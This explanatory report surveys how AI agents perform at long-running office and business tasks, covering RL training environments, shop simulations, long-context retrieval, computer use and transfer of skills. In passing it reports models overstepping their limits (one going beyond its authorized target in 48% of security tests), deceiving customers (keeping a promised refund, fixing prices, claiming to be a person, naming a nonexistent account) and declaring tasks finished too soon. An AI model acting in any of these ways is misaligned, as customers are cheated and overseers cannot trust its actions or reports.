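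The models had become dependable at following a policy they were given, but finding the right rule themselves is harder. Sierra's τ-Knowledge (2026) spreads a bank's rules over about 700 documents. The best models completed only about a quarter of the tasks on one attempt, and did much worse when they had to succeed on repeated attempts.

### Running a shop for months

Long-running business simulations test whether a model can keep to a plan. In Vending-Bench, which Backlund and Petersson of the startup Andon Labs published in February 2025, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine. It finds suppliers by email, orders stock, sets prices and pays a fee of $2 a day. Each task is easy, but a full run is so long that the model has to keep its own records to keep track of what it has ordered.

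Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. But every model failed in some runs. Some forgot orders or assumed goods had arrived before they had. In one run, Claude failed to restock because of such a mistake, decided to close the business, and then tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Models rarely recovered from this kind of failure. The failures did not coincide with the model's memory filling up, so lost information can't be the whole explanation.

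Vending-Bench 2, released in November 2025, simulates a year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Gemini 3 Pro ended with an average of about $5,500, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised the record to about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn around $63,000, so even a model that keeps to its plan for a year may run the business badly. Opus 4.6 no longer lost track of its plan, but it pursued profit so single-mindedly that it promised a customer a refund and then kept the money. In a version with competing machines, it arranged to fix prices. A firm would still have to supervise a model like this.

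Real customers cause more trouble than simulated ones. In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. For a while it also claimed to be a person wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic's second trial, described in December 2025, used newer models, better tools for tracking costs and customers, and required checks before quoting a price. The shop then rarely had a loss-making week, but staff could still talk the AI into bad ideas, including a contract for onions that would have broken a 1958 American law. When the Wall Street Journal put a similar AI-run vending machine in its newsroom, reporters persuaded the AI to give away its stock, including a PlayStation, and the business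 lost hundreds of dollars.

These trials suggest that models have become much better at keeping a business going but remain easy to manipulate. A simulated workplace could train them to resist manipulation by including colleagues who argue, flatter and forge documents, provided that its grader penalises models for giving in.

### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

Data from inside an AI company comes closer to ordinary employment than METR's tests do, because the tasks arise from the work itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often the company's agents complete tasks that its researchers delegate to them. The Rundown AI gives the figures for tasks completed without human intervention:

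| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Estimated success rates also varied by type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models for users. Code is usually easier to grade than most office work, so a task can evidently be hard even when it can be checked automatically.

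The success rates for tasks of different lengths provide another test of Ord's model. Tasks in the second band are about twice as long as those in the first, so under the model their success rate should be the square of the first band's, or 21% in October and 5% in March. The actual rates were 35% and 13%. Agents again failed less often on long tasks than a constant failure rate implies, perhaps because they had time to find and fix their mistakes, or because researchers chose long tasks that looked manageable.

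Ord's formula also gives a rough estimate of improvement, in which the failure rate per hour of work nearly halved between March and October in both bands. That is one halving about every seven and a half months, half the speed of METR's latest trend. But OpenAI's mix of tasks changed over this period. The agents improved less than this estimate if researchers learned which tasks to delegate, and more if researchers began to hand over harder work.

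The level is also far lower than on METR's tests. An agent that completes 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of less than about three hours, while GPT-6 Astra's horizon on METR's tasks is about a working week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds an even larger gap at 80% reliability, where horizons projected from METR's data are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. He inferred the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on a general index of capabilities, so the exact ratios depend on that conversion. But a gap in this direction is to be expected, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria, whereas a researcher's request may depend on earlier experiments and conversations.

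An agent that needs help can still save time. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported in September that people had intervened in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that ended successfully. By October, the typical OpenAI researcher's agents ran for a combined 5.7 eight-hour workdays each day, eleven times as much as before. Researchers evidently find these agents worth using, but they still have to direct them and check the results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six leading models on tasks drawn from real work at Epoch AI and found that none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

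### Whether RL deserves the credit

METR's time horizons can't show what caused the improvement, because METR measures them on finished products. Between o3 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI changed the pretraining, the RL, the amount of reasoning and the software around the model. Isolating the effect of RL requires comparing the same model before and after RL training.

In CORECRAFT, a simulated seller of computer parts, GLM 4.6 met every criterion on more tasks after RL than before, with no new pretraining. This result does not show whether the model also became better at keeping to a plan for weeks.

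*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models before and after RL on mathematics, code and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved as many problems or more when both had enough attempts. RL had mostly made the models more reliable at solving problems they could already solve occasionally.

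This is close to a definition of reliability, though Yue and colleagues presented it as a limit of RL. It also fits the group-relative method, in which a model learns only from tasks that it sometimes passes and sometimes fails. On METR's tasks, RL should turn many of GPT-5's mixed results into consistent successes, but do little directly for the third of tasks that the model always failed. The limit may not be fixed, since *ProRL* (2025), a paper from the chipmaker Nvidia, found that much longer RL led a model to solutions that the original model had not found in any of its attempts.

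Longer reasoning is harder to separate from RL, because RL taught models to reason at length. During training, DeepSeek-R1's answers grew longer without anyone instructing it to write more, and the model began to go back over its earlier steps. This kind of error repair lets a long task succeed despite imperfect steps, and it may explain why reasoning models were not misled by their own mistakes in Sinha and colleagues' experiment. The benefit depends on both RL during training and extra computing each time the model runs.

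Better pretraining lets a model succeed at least occasionally on more tasks, so it can learn from environments that would have been useless to a weaker model. This makes it misleading to assign pretraining and RL fixed shares of the credit for progress. Greenblatt thinks better environments have mattered a good deal, but in his essay for Redwood Research he guesses that they will not be the most important factor in future progress. In Redwood Research's review of 2025, he noted that large increases in RL and several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's had produced faster progress but no very large jumps.

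Developers can also make a model more reliable without further training by improving the software around it. *Continual Learning Exam*, for example, reports a large gap between agent programs. Anthropic's second shop did better partly because the software forced the model to check costs before quoting a price. METR chooses a suitable program for each model before testing it, so some of the growth in time horizons may come from better programs.

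This evidence supports a limited version of Mechanize's claim. RL has improved the two abilities that Barnett and his co-founders found lacking, by making models more consistent at tasks they can sometimes do and teaching them to check their work. However, most of the direct evidence comes from mathematics and code, and the largest gains in long-term planning come from products in which RL was not the only thing that changed. A lab could test the stronger claim by training two copies of one pretrained model, one with the usual RL on mathematics and code and the other with the same amount of RL in simulated workplaces. It would then run both copies eight times on tasks that last from an hour to a month, using the same agent software and the same computing per attempt. If Mechanize is right, the advantage of the copy trained in simulated workplaces should grow with the length of the task.

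## Long context, agency and multimodality

The other three shortcomings Barnett and colleagues listed were weak long-context ability, poor agency and poor multimodality. Models have since improved at all three, most clearly at operating ordinary software from screenshots. They still have trouble combining many scattered facts, detecting when a task changes halfway through, and following live sound and video.

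### Finding one fact and combining many

Developers measure the maximum length of a model's context in tokens. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, accepts up to 922,000 tokens of input, or roughly 700,000 words, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*. That is about nine working weeks of correspondence for an account administrator who deals with 100 messages a day of 150 words each.

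A model can accept a long text and still use it poorly. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) treats the advertised context length as a limit on input only, because finding a fact, combining many facts and reasoning in several steps can each fail at a different length. Models already had this problem in April 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which accepted a million tokens.

OpenAI tests retrieval with a benchmark called MRCR. In a long artificial conversation, the user makes the same request several times, for example for a poem about a particular animal, and the model has to reproduce one of the answers, such as the third. GPT-4.1 scored about 57% at 128,000 tokens and 46% at a million with only two requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, released in September 2026, scored 96.3% on a harder version with eight requests in conversations of 512,000 to a million tokens,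 compared with 73.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Questions that depend on many facts are harder. A model needs only one message to find Hallam Instruments' purchase order number, but it needs every rejection to count the invoices that customers rejected last year because of a wrong address. If there were 30 rejections and the model had a 98% chance of finding each one, it would find them all only about 55% of the time.

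Longer texts make both kinds of question harder because of how models read. To choose each word, a model gives every token in the context a weight, and the weights add up to 1. In a simplified version with one relevant token, whose relevance score is s points above those of n irrelevant tokens:

weight of the relevant token = e^s ÷ (e^s + n)

With s = 10, the relevant token gets about 69% of the weight when there are 10,000 other tokens and about 2% when there are a million. Training can raise s for a distinctive fact, but to answer a question about 30 facts, the model has to divide the weight among them or collect them one at a time. Real models perform many such steps, so the formula shows only why longer contexts tend to reduce performance.

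The GraphWalks test measures both abilities on the same material, a list of connections between points that fills the context. In the easier version, the model names every point that leads directly to a given one, and in the harder version it follows connections outward from a starting point. According to Anthropic's June 2026 results, relayed by Agentpedia, Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 out of 100 on the easier version and 79.4 on the harder one at a million tokens. At 256,000 tokens, it scored 91.1 on the harder version.

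Models can struggle with a text that isn't extremely long if the questions about it are hard. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) keeps its artificial texts at 128,000 tokens and makes the questions harder. Leading models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did well on several of the basic tasks, but their scores fell sharply as the difficulty rose. *SCOUT* (2026) warns that near-perfect scores at finding a single planted fact make the long-context problem falsely appear solved. According to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), the older standard test RULER is now too easy for the best models, but OOLONG, which asks for totals across hundreds of small items, is not.

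### Summaries, notes and searchable records

Agents often produce more text than fits in their context, which has to hold every command and its output. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the model summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. The quality of the summary affects how often the agent succeeds. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, had one model do programming tasks while different models wrote its summaries. The success rate ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%, depending on which model wrote them.

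They then used RL to train models to write better summaries. During training, GLM-4.5-Air had a context of 80,000 tokens. Whenever fewer than about 10,000 remained, it wrote a summary of the goal, the actions taken, the unresolved errors and the likely next steps. It then continued from this summary and its last two exchanges with the environment. The grader scored only the final result, and the update applied that score to both the summaries and the work. The table shows success rates on two programming tests. All four versions of the model used summaries during the tests.

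| Training of GLM-4.5-Air | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No RL | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| RL without summaries | 62.5% | 23.6% |
| RL with summaries, but no training on writing them | 64.5% | 21.7% |
| RL that also trained the summaries | 66.4% | 26.2% |

The fully trained model also beat a version that trained with a context twice as long and kept its whole history during the tests. That version scored 64.0% and 22.1%. The fully trained model's summaries grew longer and more detailed during training, whereas those of the model in the third row grew shorter. Some of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, and the researchers used only 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. But a smaller model showed the same pattern, and its score on Terminal-Bench rose from 12.4% to 20.2% when RL also trained the summaries. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the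 GLM models, has since used the method to train GLM-5.2.

It is difficult to know how much credit a summary deserves. *RECAP* (2026) points out that its effect depends on many later actions and perhaps on later summaries too, and proposes an additional signal that evaluates each summary directly. Li and colleagues instead reduce the credit that goes to earlier parts of a rollout:

credit used = λ^N × credit calculated within that part

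Here N is the number of tokens the model wrote afterwards, and λ is slightly below 1. Without this correction, training treats the final result as if it had come immediately after each part, and the score on SWE-bench Verified falls from 66.4% to 63.0%. The method also replaces the group-relative comparison with a second model that learns to predict success, much as in the temporal difference learning that Richard Sutton recommends. This is partly because a group of attempts isn't finished until its slowest attempt is, and the wait is longer when some attempts include several summaries.

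OpenAI's latest approach relies less on summaries. In its programming agent Codex, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes that carry over from one context to the next, and can search the full text of earlier contexts for details it did not write down. OpenAI says that repeated summaries can lose why a fix failed, and Dwarkesh Patel has made a similar complaint about Claude Code.

Another approach keeps the material outside the context from the start. In a recursive language model, a long document is stored as a variable in a running program. The model writes code to search the document or split it up, and can send pieces to other models. Johannes Hagemann of Prime Intellect told Sequoia Capital that existing models did better on very long tasks with this set-up, even without training for it, and that his company planned to train models in it next. *Trained Agentic Context Management* describes a small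 model trained for similar work. Each agent reads at most 8,000 tokens, so longer documents require more agents.

Whether an agent should summarise its history or keep all of it depends on the job. In *MINTEval* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite recalled single facts with more than 80% accuracy when it had the full record, far better than systems that relied on retrieval or stored memories. In programming, much of the old output no longer matters, so a good summary helps by leaving it out. An account administrator would need both a summary and the full record, since most of last month's messages no longer matter unless a customer disputes one.

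### Acting without step-by-step instructions

In office work, agency includes using the available tools to carry out instructions, choosing intermediate goals, asking when something is unclear, responding to interruptions and working with others. Models have improved most at carrying out instructions. On AutomationBench, Zapier's test of work across several business applications, Claude Fable 5 scored 17.4% in mid-2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 51.4% for Fable 5's successor and 53.9% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

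Progress at choosing goals is easiest to see in games. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed, a later version of the game in which Claude got stuck in a cave in early 2025. It played from screenshots alone, without the maps and other aids that earlier Claude models had needed. ARC-AGI-3 is a more direct test, because the model has to work out both the rules and the aim of unfamiliar games without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, while Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. OpenAI changed two settings in the software around Astra for this test, so the gap may not come entirely from the models themselves.

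Games give feedback after every move, which makes it easier to tell whether a plan is working. An inbox gives less feedback, and models did worse in the simulated Microsoft mailbox described earlier, where they had to find their own assignments.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, includes interruptions and unclear instructions. In one of its 108 tasks, the model files an expense claim. It reads the company's policy, gathers receipts from an email account and a bank website, and finds the employee's details in an old report. While it works, a new email changes what it should claim. The evidence also contains an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, and a language model with limited knowledge of the case plays the user.

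Models often missed information that arrived partway through a task, and they guessed when they should have asked. On the six tasks that required a question to the user, Claude Opus 4.7 earned 52.0% of the available credit and GPT-5.5 earned 43.1%. Both earned about 45% on the ten tasks that changed while the model was working. These scores cover the whole task, not just whether the model asked or noticed the change, and six tasks are too few for a precise comparison. Models spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes and repairing them.

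OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better at asking questions and handling new messages during a task. It can send a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, but it waits for a reply before making important decisions. Earlier models sometimes treated a message sent mid-task as a new goal and forgot the original request, while Astra is supposed to fit the message into the existing task. OpenAI illustrates this with examples but gives no scores. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that early users complained that the newer GPT-6.2 models got stuck in unproductive loops and declared tasks finished too soon. OpenAI replied that some of these reviewers had missed last-minute improvements.

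An AI employee that takes initiative also has to stay within its authority. In an OpenAI security test that sets a difficult or impossible task, GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards went beyond its authorized target in 48% of cases. GPT-6 Astra never did. This makes it safer to give Astra freedom in similar security work, but the limits of authority in an office are seldom as clear.

Developers mostly describe coordination within teams of AI agents, where a lead agent divides the work, instructs subagents and combines their results. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports Anthropic's statement that Claude Opus 5 is better at delegating this way without being told to. Anthropic also says that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, but the company's published table of results includes no coordination test. Subagents share the lead agent's goal and do as it asks, but the sales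 manager at the equipment supplier may refuse a request, answer three days late or want something different. Skill at managing subagents may therefore be of limited help with colleagues.

### Operating a computer from screenshots

A person can use almost any office program by looking at the screen and clicking. A model does the same in a loop. The software around it takes a screenshot, divides it into small patches and converts them into a form that the model can read along with the instruction. The model replies with an action, such as clicking at certain coordinates or typing a word. The software carries it out, waits for the screen to update and takes another screenshot. This lets a model work with programs that have no special interface for AI, such as a twenty-year-old stock system.

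A model using a computer first has to find the right button on the screen. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests this in professional software, GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.9%. A single wrong click rarely ruins a task, because the next screenshot shows that something went wrong.

The tasks in the original OSWorld test take people about two minutes each. According to GReverse, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 28.0% of them in February 2025. People completed 72.4%, and gentic.news counted about ten models above that level by mid-2026. In August, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%. The developers corrected faulty tasks in 2025, so the early and late scores aren't exactly comparable, but the models clearly exceed the human baseline on short tasks.

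OSWorld 2.0 is much harder. Its median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, and tasks have 27 checkpoints on average. Two people worked through every task before release, and the researchers removed those that remained infeasible, so a careful person should be able to finish the rest. Steel.dev ranks models by partial score, the share of checkpoints they pass, because it separates them better. Epoch AI charts the share of tasks completed in full, which is closer to what an employer needs, since an expense claim with the wrong amount is of little use even if every other field is right.

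| Model | Partial score | Tasks completed in full | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.5% | 8.3% | The benchmark's developers |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.5% | 13.0% | The benchmark's developers |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | The benchmark's developers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | 27.3% | Snorkel AI, a co-author |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI, a co-author |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic |

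Anthropic changed some tasks and the grading for Fable 5.1, so the last row is hard to compare with the rest. On a newer version, OSWorld 2.1, Anthropic reports partial scores of 89.3% for Fable 5.2 and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra, using only the tasks that work without internet access. It gives no figures for full completion. If Fable 5.2 follows the pattern in the table, it still leaves a large share of the tasks unfinished.

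Clicking and typing cause few of the remaining failures. OSWorld 2.0 attributes them to forgotten instructions, missed updates, unchecked results and a failure to work out unstated facts, all of which are closer to weaknesses in long context and agency. GPT-5.5 did 78% of its work through code, files and direct connections to the software, so its score is a weaker measure of how well it can see. In June, the models whose results the paper breaks down by task length completed at best 20–24% of tasks under 45 minutes and none over 163 minutes.

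### Sound, video and spatial layout

Much office work takes place in meetings and phone calls. GPT-6.2 Astra accepts text and images but no audio or video, so a firm has to connect it to a transcription system. A transcript records that a customer said "fine", but usually not that she hesitated first. Delays also matter more in conversation than in email, because people expect an answer within a second or so.

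Video causes a similar problem, because a model that works from screenshots sees only a series of still images. The OSWorld 2.0 software waits three seconds after each action. In six of the tasks, the screen changes between the model's looking and acting, for example because a pop-up window moves. Such movement is rare in a customer database but common in a video call or on a shared whiteboard.

Models are also weak at some spatial tasks. Brandrums reports that in mid-2026 leading models scored below 40% on Blueprint-Bench 2, a test of spatial reasoning. On the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that depend on geometry or exact layout, such as rebuilding an object in design software, GPT-5.5 earned 51.2% of the available credit and Claude Opus 4.7 earned 43.9%.

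Visual weaknesses can shrink quickly, however. On a test of reading sheet music for string quartets, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.19 out of 1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.84. On Chartography, a test of reading charts, Claude's score rose from 44.8% with Fable 5.1 to 73.4% with Fable 5.2. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says whether these gains came from better pretraining or from practice on similar images.

### Which weaknesses more practice could fix

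Of the three, weak agency looks most like the result of too little practice. A model can ask a colleague a question or check its inbox again without any new kind of input, but early training environments gave it little reason to do so. For example, the Slack tool that Mechanize's founders criticised in 2025 gave a model no practice at being interrupted. Barber and Denain later found growing interest in environments where the model exchanges several messages with a user. This evidence is indirect, because it shows that models had little practice and later improved, but not that practice caused the improvement.

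There is also a strong case that practice improves computer use. Models' scores rose from well below the human level to above it in about 18 months, while labs were buying copies of websites and office programs to train them on. Scale AI, which sells such environments, says open models trained in them improved on the corresponding public tests, but gives no figures. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra's gains in professional work partly to "targeted training for professional environments".

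Long-context ability probably depends more on a model's size, design and pretraining than on practice in RL environments. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Sol with Luna, a cheaper model from the same family. Luna comes close to Sol on many tests, but on MRCR, a long-context test, it scores 41.3% to Sol's 91.5%. If RL practice were the main cause, two models from the same developer and generation should differ less, unless OpenAI trained Luna less on long texts. However, Li and colleagues' experiment shows that RL can teach a model what to carry forward when its context is full. This makes a limited context easier to work with, but the model must still be able to use the information it keeps.

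Live speech and video depend even more on the model's design. A model can't learn to notice hesitation from a simulated phone call if it receives only a transcript. Before practice in a simulated workplace can teach a model when to interrupt a customer, its developer has to build it to accept sound and respond while the customer is still talking.

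## Whether skills learned in simulation transfer to new work

Mechanize's founders expect a model that has practised in thousands of simulated workplaces to do well in ones it has never seen. If they are wrong, developers will have to simulate almost every job they want to automate. In experiments from 2026, skills transferred well to new tasks in a familiar environment and moderately well to new software. Results for new kinds of work are mixed, and researchers have hardly begun to measure transfer to real workplaces.

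Suppose a model trains as the account administrator in a simulation of the laboratory equipment supplier. A request to change another customer's address is a new task in the same environment. Doing the same job at a firm with a different customer database involves new software, and running the payroll is a new occupation. The model could also move from the simulation to the real supplier, with its actual customers and staff. Researchers don't always distinguish between these changes. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) notes that they use the term "environment scaling" for collecting more attempts at a fixed test, for adding tasks under the same rules, and for building worlds with different rules.

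### New tasks in a familiar environment

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 models in five text-based environments. Training the larger model, with 7 billion weights, on only the easier half of the tasks in a simulated online shop raised its score on the harder half from 17.4% to 77.5%. The CORECRAFT experiment described earlier found a smaller gain, of 11 percentage points, on unseen tasks at the same fictional firm used in training.

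This is useful to an employer whose work resembles the simulation, because developers don't have to anticipate every request. But a model can do well on such tests by learning how one shop works, which would be of little use elsewhere.

### New software

Researchers need many environments to test transfer to new software, and language models can now write them. *Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to invent 1,000 applications for shopping, travel, finance and other everyday uses, starting from the names of 100 popular websites. For each application, GPT-5 wrote ten tasks, then a database for those tasks, sample records, tools for reading and changing the records, and code for checking the result. The pipeline ran each component and sent errors back to GPT-5 to fix. An average environment had 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code, and cost 57 cents to generate. A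 typical Mechanize task, by contrast, takes an engineer about a week.

The researchers then trained three Qwen3 models with the group-relative method on 526 of these environments and 3,315 tasks, with 16 attempts per task. None of the environments copied the three tests the researchers used afterwards. BFCLv3 tests whether a model calls software functions correctly, τ²-bench simulates customer service, and MCP-Universe connects the model to real services such as maps and financial data. The table shows scores before and after training.

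| Model | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.9 → 64.5 | 15.8 → 22.6 | 6.2 → 6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8 → 65.9 | 26.4 → 33.5 | 6.7 → 11.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.3 → 70.2 | 36.7 → 39.0 | 8.4 → 12.3 |

All nine scores rose, so the models learned something that carried over to unfamiliar tools. Most of what carried over was fairly basic. The 8B model gained 26.7 points on the BFCLv3 questions that needed the fewest function calls, but only 1.1 on those that needed the most. Its score for resisting hallucination also fell, from 76.4 to 70.8. Wang and colleagues think this is probably because training rewarded well-formed tool calls and penalised refusals.

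Skills learned in a single, more detailed simulated company can also transfer. After GLM 4.6 was trained in CORECRAFT, the simulated seller of computer parts, its score rose from 68.7% to 76.1% on the retail part of τ²-bench and from 18.8% to 25.6% on Toolathlon, a set of 108 long tasks in 32 applications. The share of Toolathlon tasks that it passed in all three runs rose from 9.3% to 17.6%. These tasks include grading coursework and managing servers, which have little to do with selling computer parts.

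Mehta and colleagues attribute this to the quality, variety and realism of their environment. But they did not train the same model in a less realistic version, so the experiment can't show that realism was responsible. GLM 4.6, with 357 billion weights, is also far larger than the Qwen models, which may help. *EnvScaler* (2026), which used 191 generated environments, found that RL gave less consistent gains in smaller models. It attributes this to smaller models exploring less well and being more easily misled by noisy scores.

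### New kinds of work

Transfer is much weaker when both the work and the software change. Xi and colleagues trained a model in each of their five environments (the online shop, a search engine, a simulated household, an item-crafting game and a grid world) and tested it in the other four. On average, the 7B model improved by 41 points in the environment it had trained in and by 3.4 points in the others.

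Individual results varied widely around the averages. Practice with the search engine raised the 7B model's score in the online shop from 28.6 to 47.1, because the model had learned to search for a few key details instead of pasting in the whole request. Practice in the grid world lowered the shop score to 10.3, because the grid world lists the valid actions at every step and the model came to depend on this list. Similarly, a model trained on software with helpful menus could struggle with an old inventory system that has none.

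*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, found that RL in one environment usually made a Llama model with 8 billion weights worse in others. In one series of runs, training in an online shop lowered its success rate in a simulated household from 25.8% to 10.8%. After training in the household, Xi and colleagues' model with 7 billion weights improved in the shop, but Liu and colleagues' model got worse there. Transfer evidently depends on the starting model and the details of training as well as the environments.

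In Liu and colleagues' experiments, training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle about pushing boxes, preserved the model's success in other environments better than training in a realistic household did, so realism did not explain which environments worked best. They suggest that an environment helps when it gives the model a lot of information to sort through and requires long plans. They tested the effect of more information by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to what the model saw. This improved overall performance in unfamiliar environments in all six comparisons. But it mostly reduced the decline that followed RL, since the model still did worse than before RL in 14 of 15 individual tests.

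These environments are not occupations, and a household simulator may differ more from an online shop than payroll does from account administration. Toolathlon is a closer test because it covers several kinds of office work, but Mehta and colleagues publish scores by category only for the trained model, so we can't tell how much each kind of work improved. The trained model passed none of Toolathlon's five monitoring and operations tasks in all three runs.

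Practice at difficult reasoning is a poor substitute for practice at using tools. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that a model trained on hard standalone problems did much worse than a comparable Qwen model on most tests of working with tools. Adding records of tool use to pretraining, some of them from synthetic environments, narrowed the gap substantially. This supports the claim by Mechanize's founders that models lack material about how work is done.

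### Whether RL adds ability or makes it more dependable

A model can't learn an unfamiliar occupation through RL if RL only makes its existing abilities more dependable. Yue and colleagues raised this doubt in 2025, when they found that RL improved models' results when they had one attempt at a problem but not when they had many. With 128 attempts at each problem in one mathematics set, a 32-billion-weight model solved about 9% more problems before RL than after it.

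A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a simulated office has 50 routine tasks and 50 unusual ones, and RL changes the model's pass rates as follows:

| | Routine tasks | Unusual tasks | Average on one attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | Almost certainly all 100 |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50 |

Before RL, a model that succeeds at an unusual task 1% of the time has a more than 99.99% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts (1 − 0.99^1000). But if training uses groups of 16 attempts, about 85% of the groups for an unusual task contain no success (0.99^16 ≈ 0.85), and the model learns nothing from them. Routine tasks produce a steady signal, which can push the model towards habits that never work on the unusual ones. An employer who gives the model one attempt at each request would still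 prefer the trained model, even though it can no longer do the unusual half of the tasks.

The main reply in 2025 was ProRL, the experiment with much longer RL mentioned earlier. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) contrasts ProRL's result that some problems became solvable for the first time with the argument that RL can't reinforce an answer the model has no chance of producing. In practice, it is hard to tell an answer the model would never produce from one it would produce once in a million attempts.

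Work on combined skills may explain how both sides can be right. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. It gets all ten right about six times in a million attempts (0.3^10), so 1,000 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If practice on shorter tasks raises the rate for each step to 90%, it completes the full task about 35% of the time (0.9^10). RL has only made each step more reliable, but the model can now do a task that seemed out of reach. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL produces new abilities in roughly this way.

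Several controlled experiments fit this explanation. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), a small model learned to solve number puzzles using patterns that the researchers had removed from its RL training. Before RL, it could write these patterns but very rarely used them on the right puzzles. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that RL built new combinations only when the model already had the component skills. But the component skills may not always be enough. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), researchers gave a model worked examples of one-step problems and then tried four versions of RL. Even with 64 attempts per problem, none of the resulting models solved more than 1% of the two-step problems.

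Yue and colleagues suggested that models might gain more from RL if they interacted with an environment over many steps. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 problems and allowed up to five rounds of searching in each attempt.

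With 64 attempts per question, the model solved 77 of 100 sequential questions before RL and 81 afterwards. On a single attempt, its success rate fell slightly, from 36.3% to 33.5%. This is the reverse of the pattern Yue and colleagues found and, if it holds up, is good news for training in environments. But the gain depends on only six questions. The trained model solved five that the original never did and failed one that the original had solved. If RL had no effect, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 22% of the time. The search training also did not change how many mathematics problems the model solved, so it did not help with work that needed no searching.

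Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got a clearer gain by showing models worked solutions before RL. They tested five small models on mathematics with 256 attempts per problem. Ordinary RL lowered the average share of problems solved by 0.5 percentage points. Their method finds problems that the model rarely or never solves, shows the model a teacher model's worked solutions to 20 of them, and then applies RL. After three rounds, the average share was 9.8 percentage points higher than before training. The worked solutions gave the model occasional successes that RL could reinforce.

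A model that has never reconciled a set of accounts may already be able to read invoices, compare figures and write to a supplier. RL can strengthen and combine these skills. If an occupation depends on a skill the model lacks entirely, someone probably has to demonstrate it first, which fits Erdil and colleagues' proposal to train on recordings of professionals before RL.

### From the simulation to the real workplace

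A model can learn the wrong things about real work if its simulated workplace has faulty software, records that are too tidy or people who are too helpful.

Software faults are common in generated environments. Wang and colleagues had two language models inspect 100 of their Agent World Model environments, and the models reported bugs in 74% and 83%. Most bugs were minor, but by the models' estimates they made 14.0% and 11.5% of the tasks impossible. For EnvScaler's 191 environments, the same models put the share of impossible tasks at 57.1% and 46.8%. Yet the 8B model trained in EnvScaler scored higher on τ²-bench than the one trained in Agent World Model, 39.4% to 33.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that some of EnvScaler's training tasks may overlap with those of τ²-bench. On BFCLv3, the EnvScaler model's score fell from 53.8% before training to 36.8% after. A model trained in faulty environments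 can therefore still score well on a particular test, especially if the training tasks resemble it.

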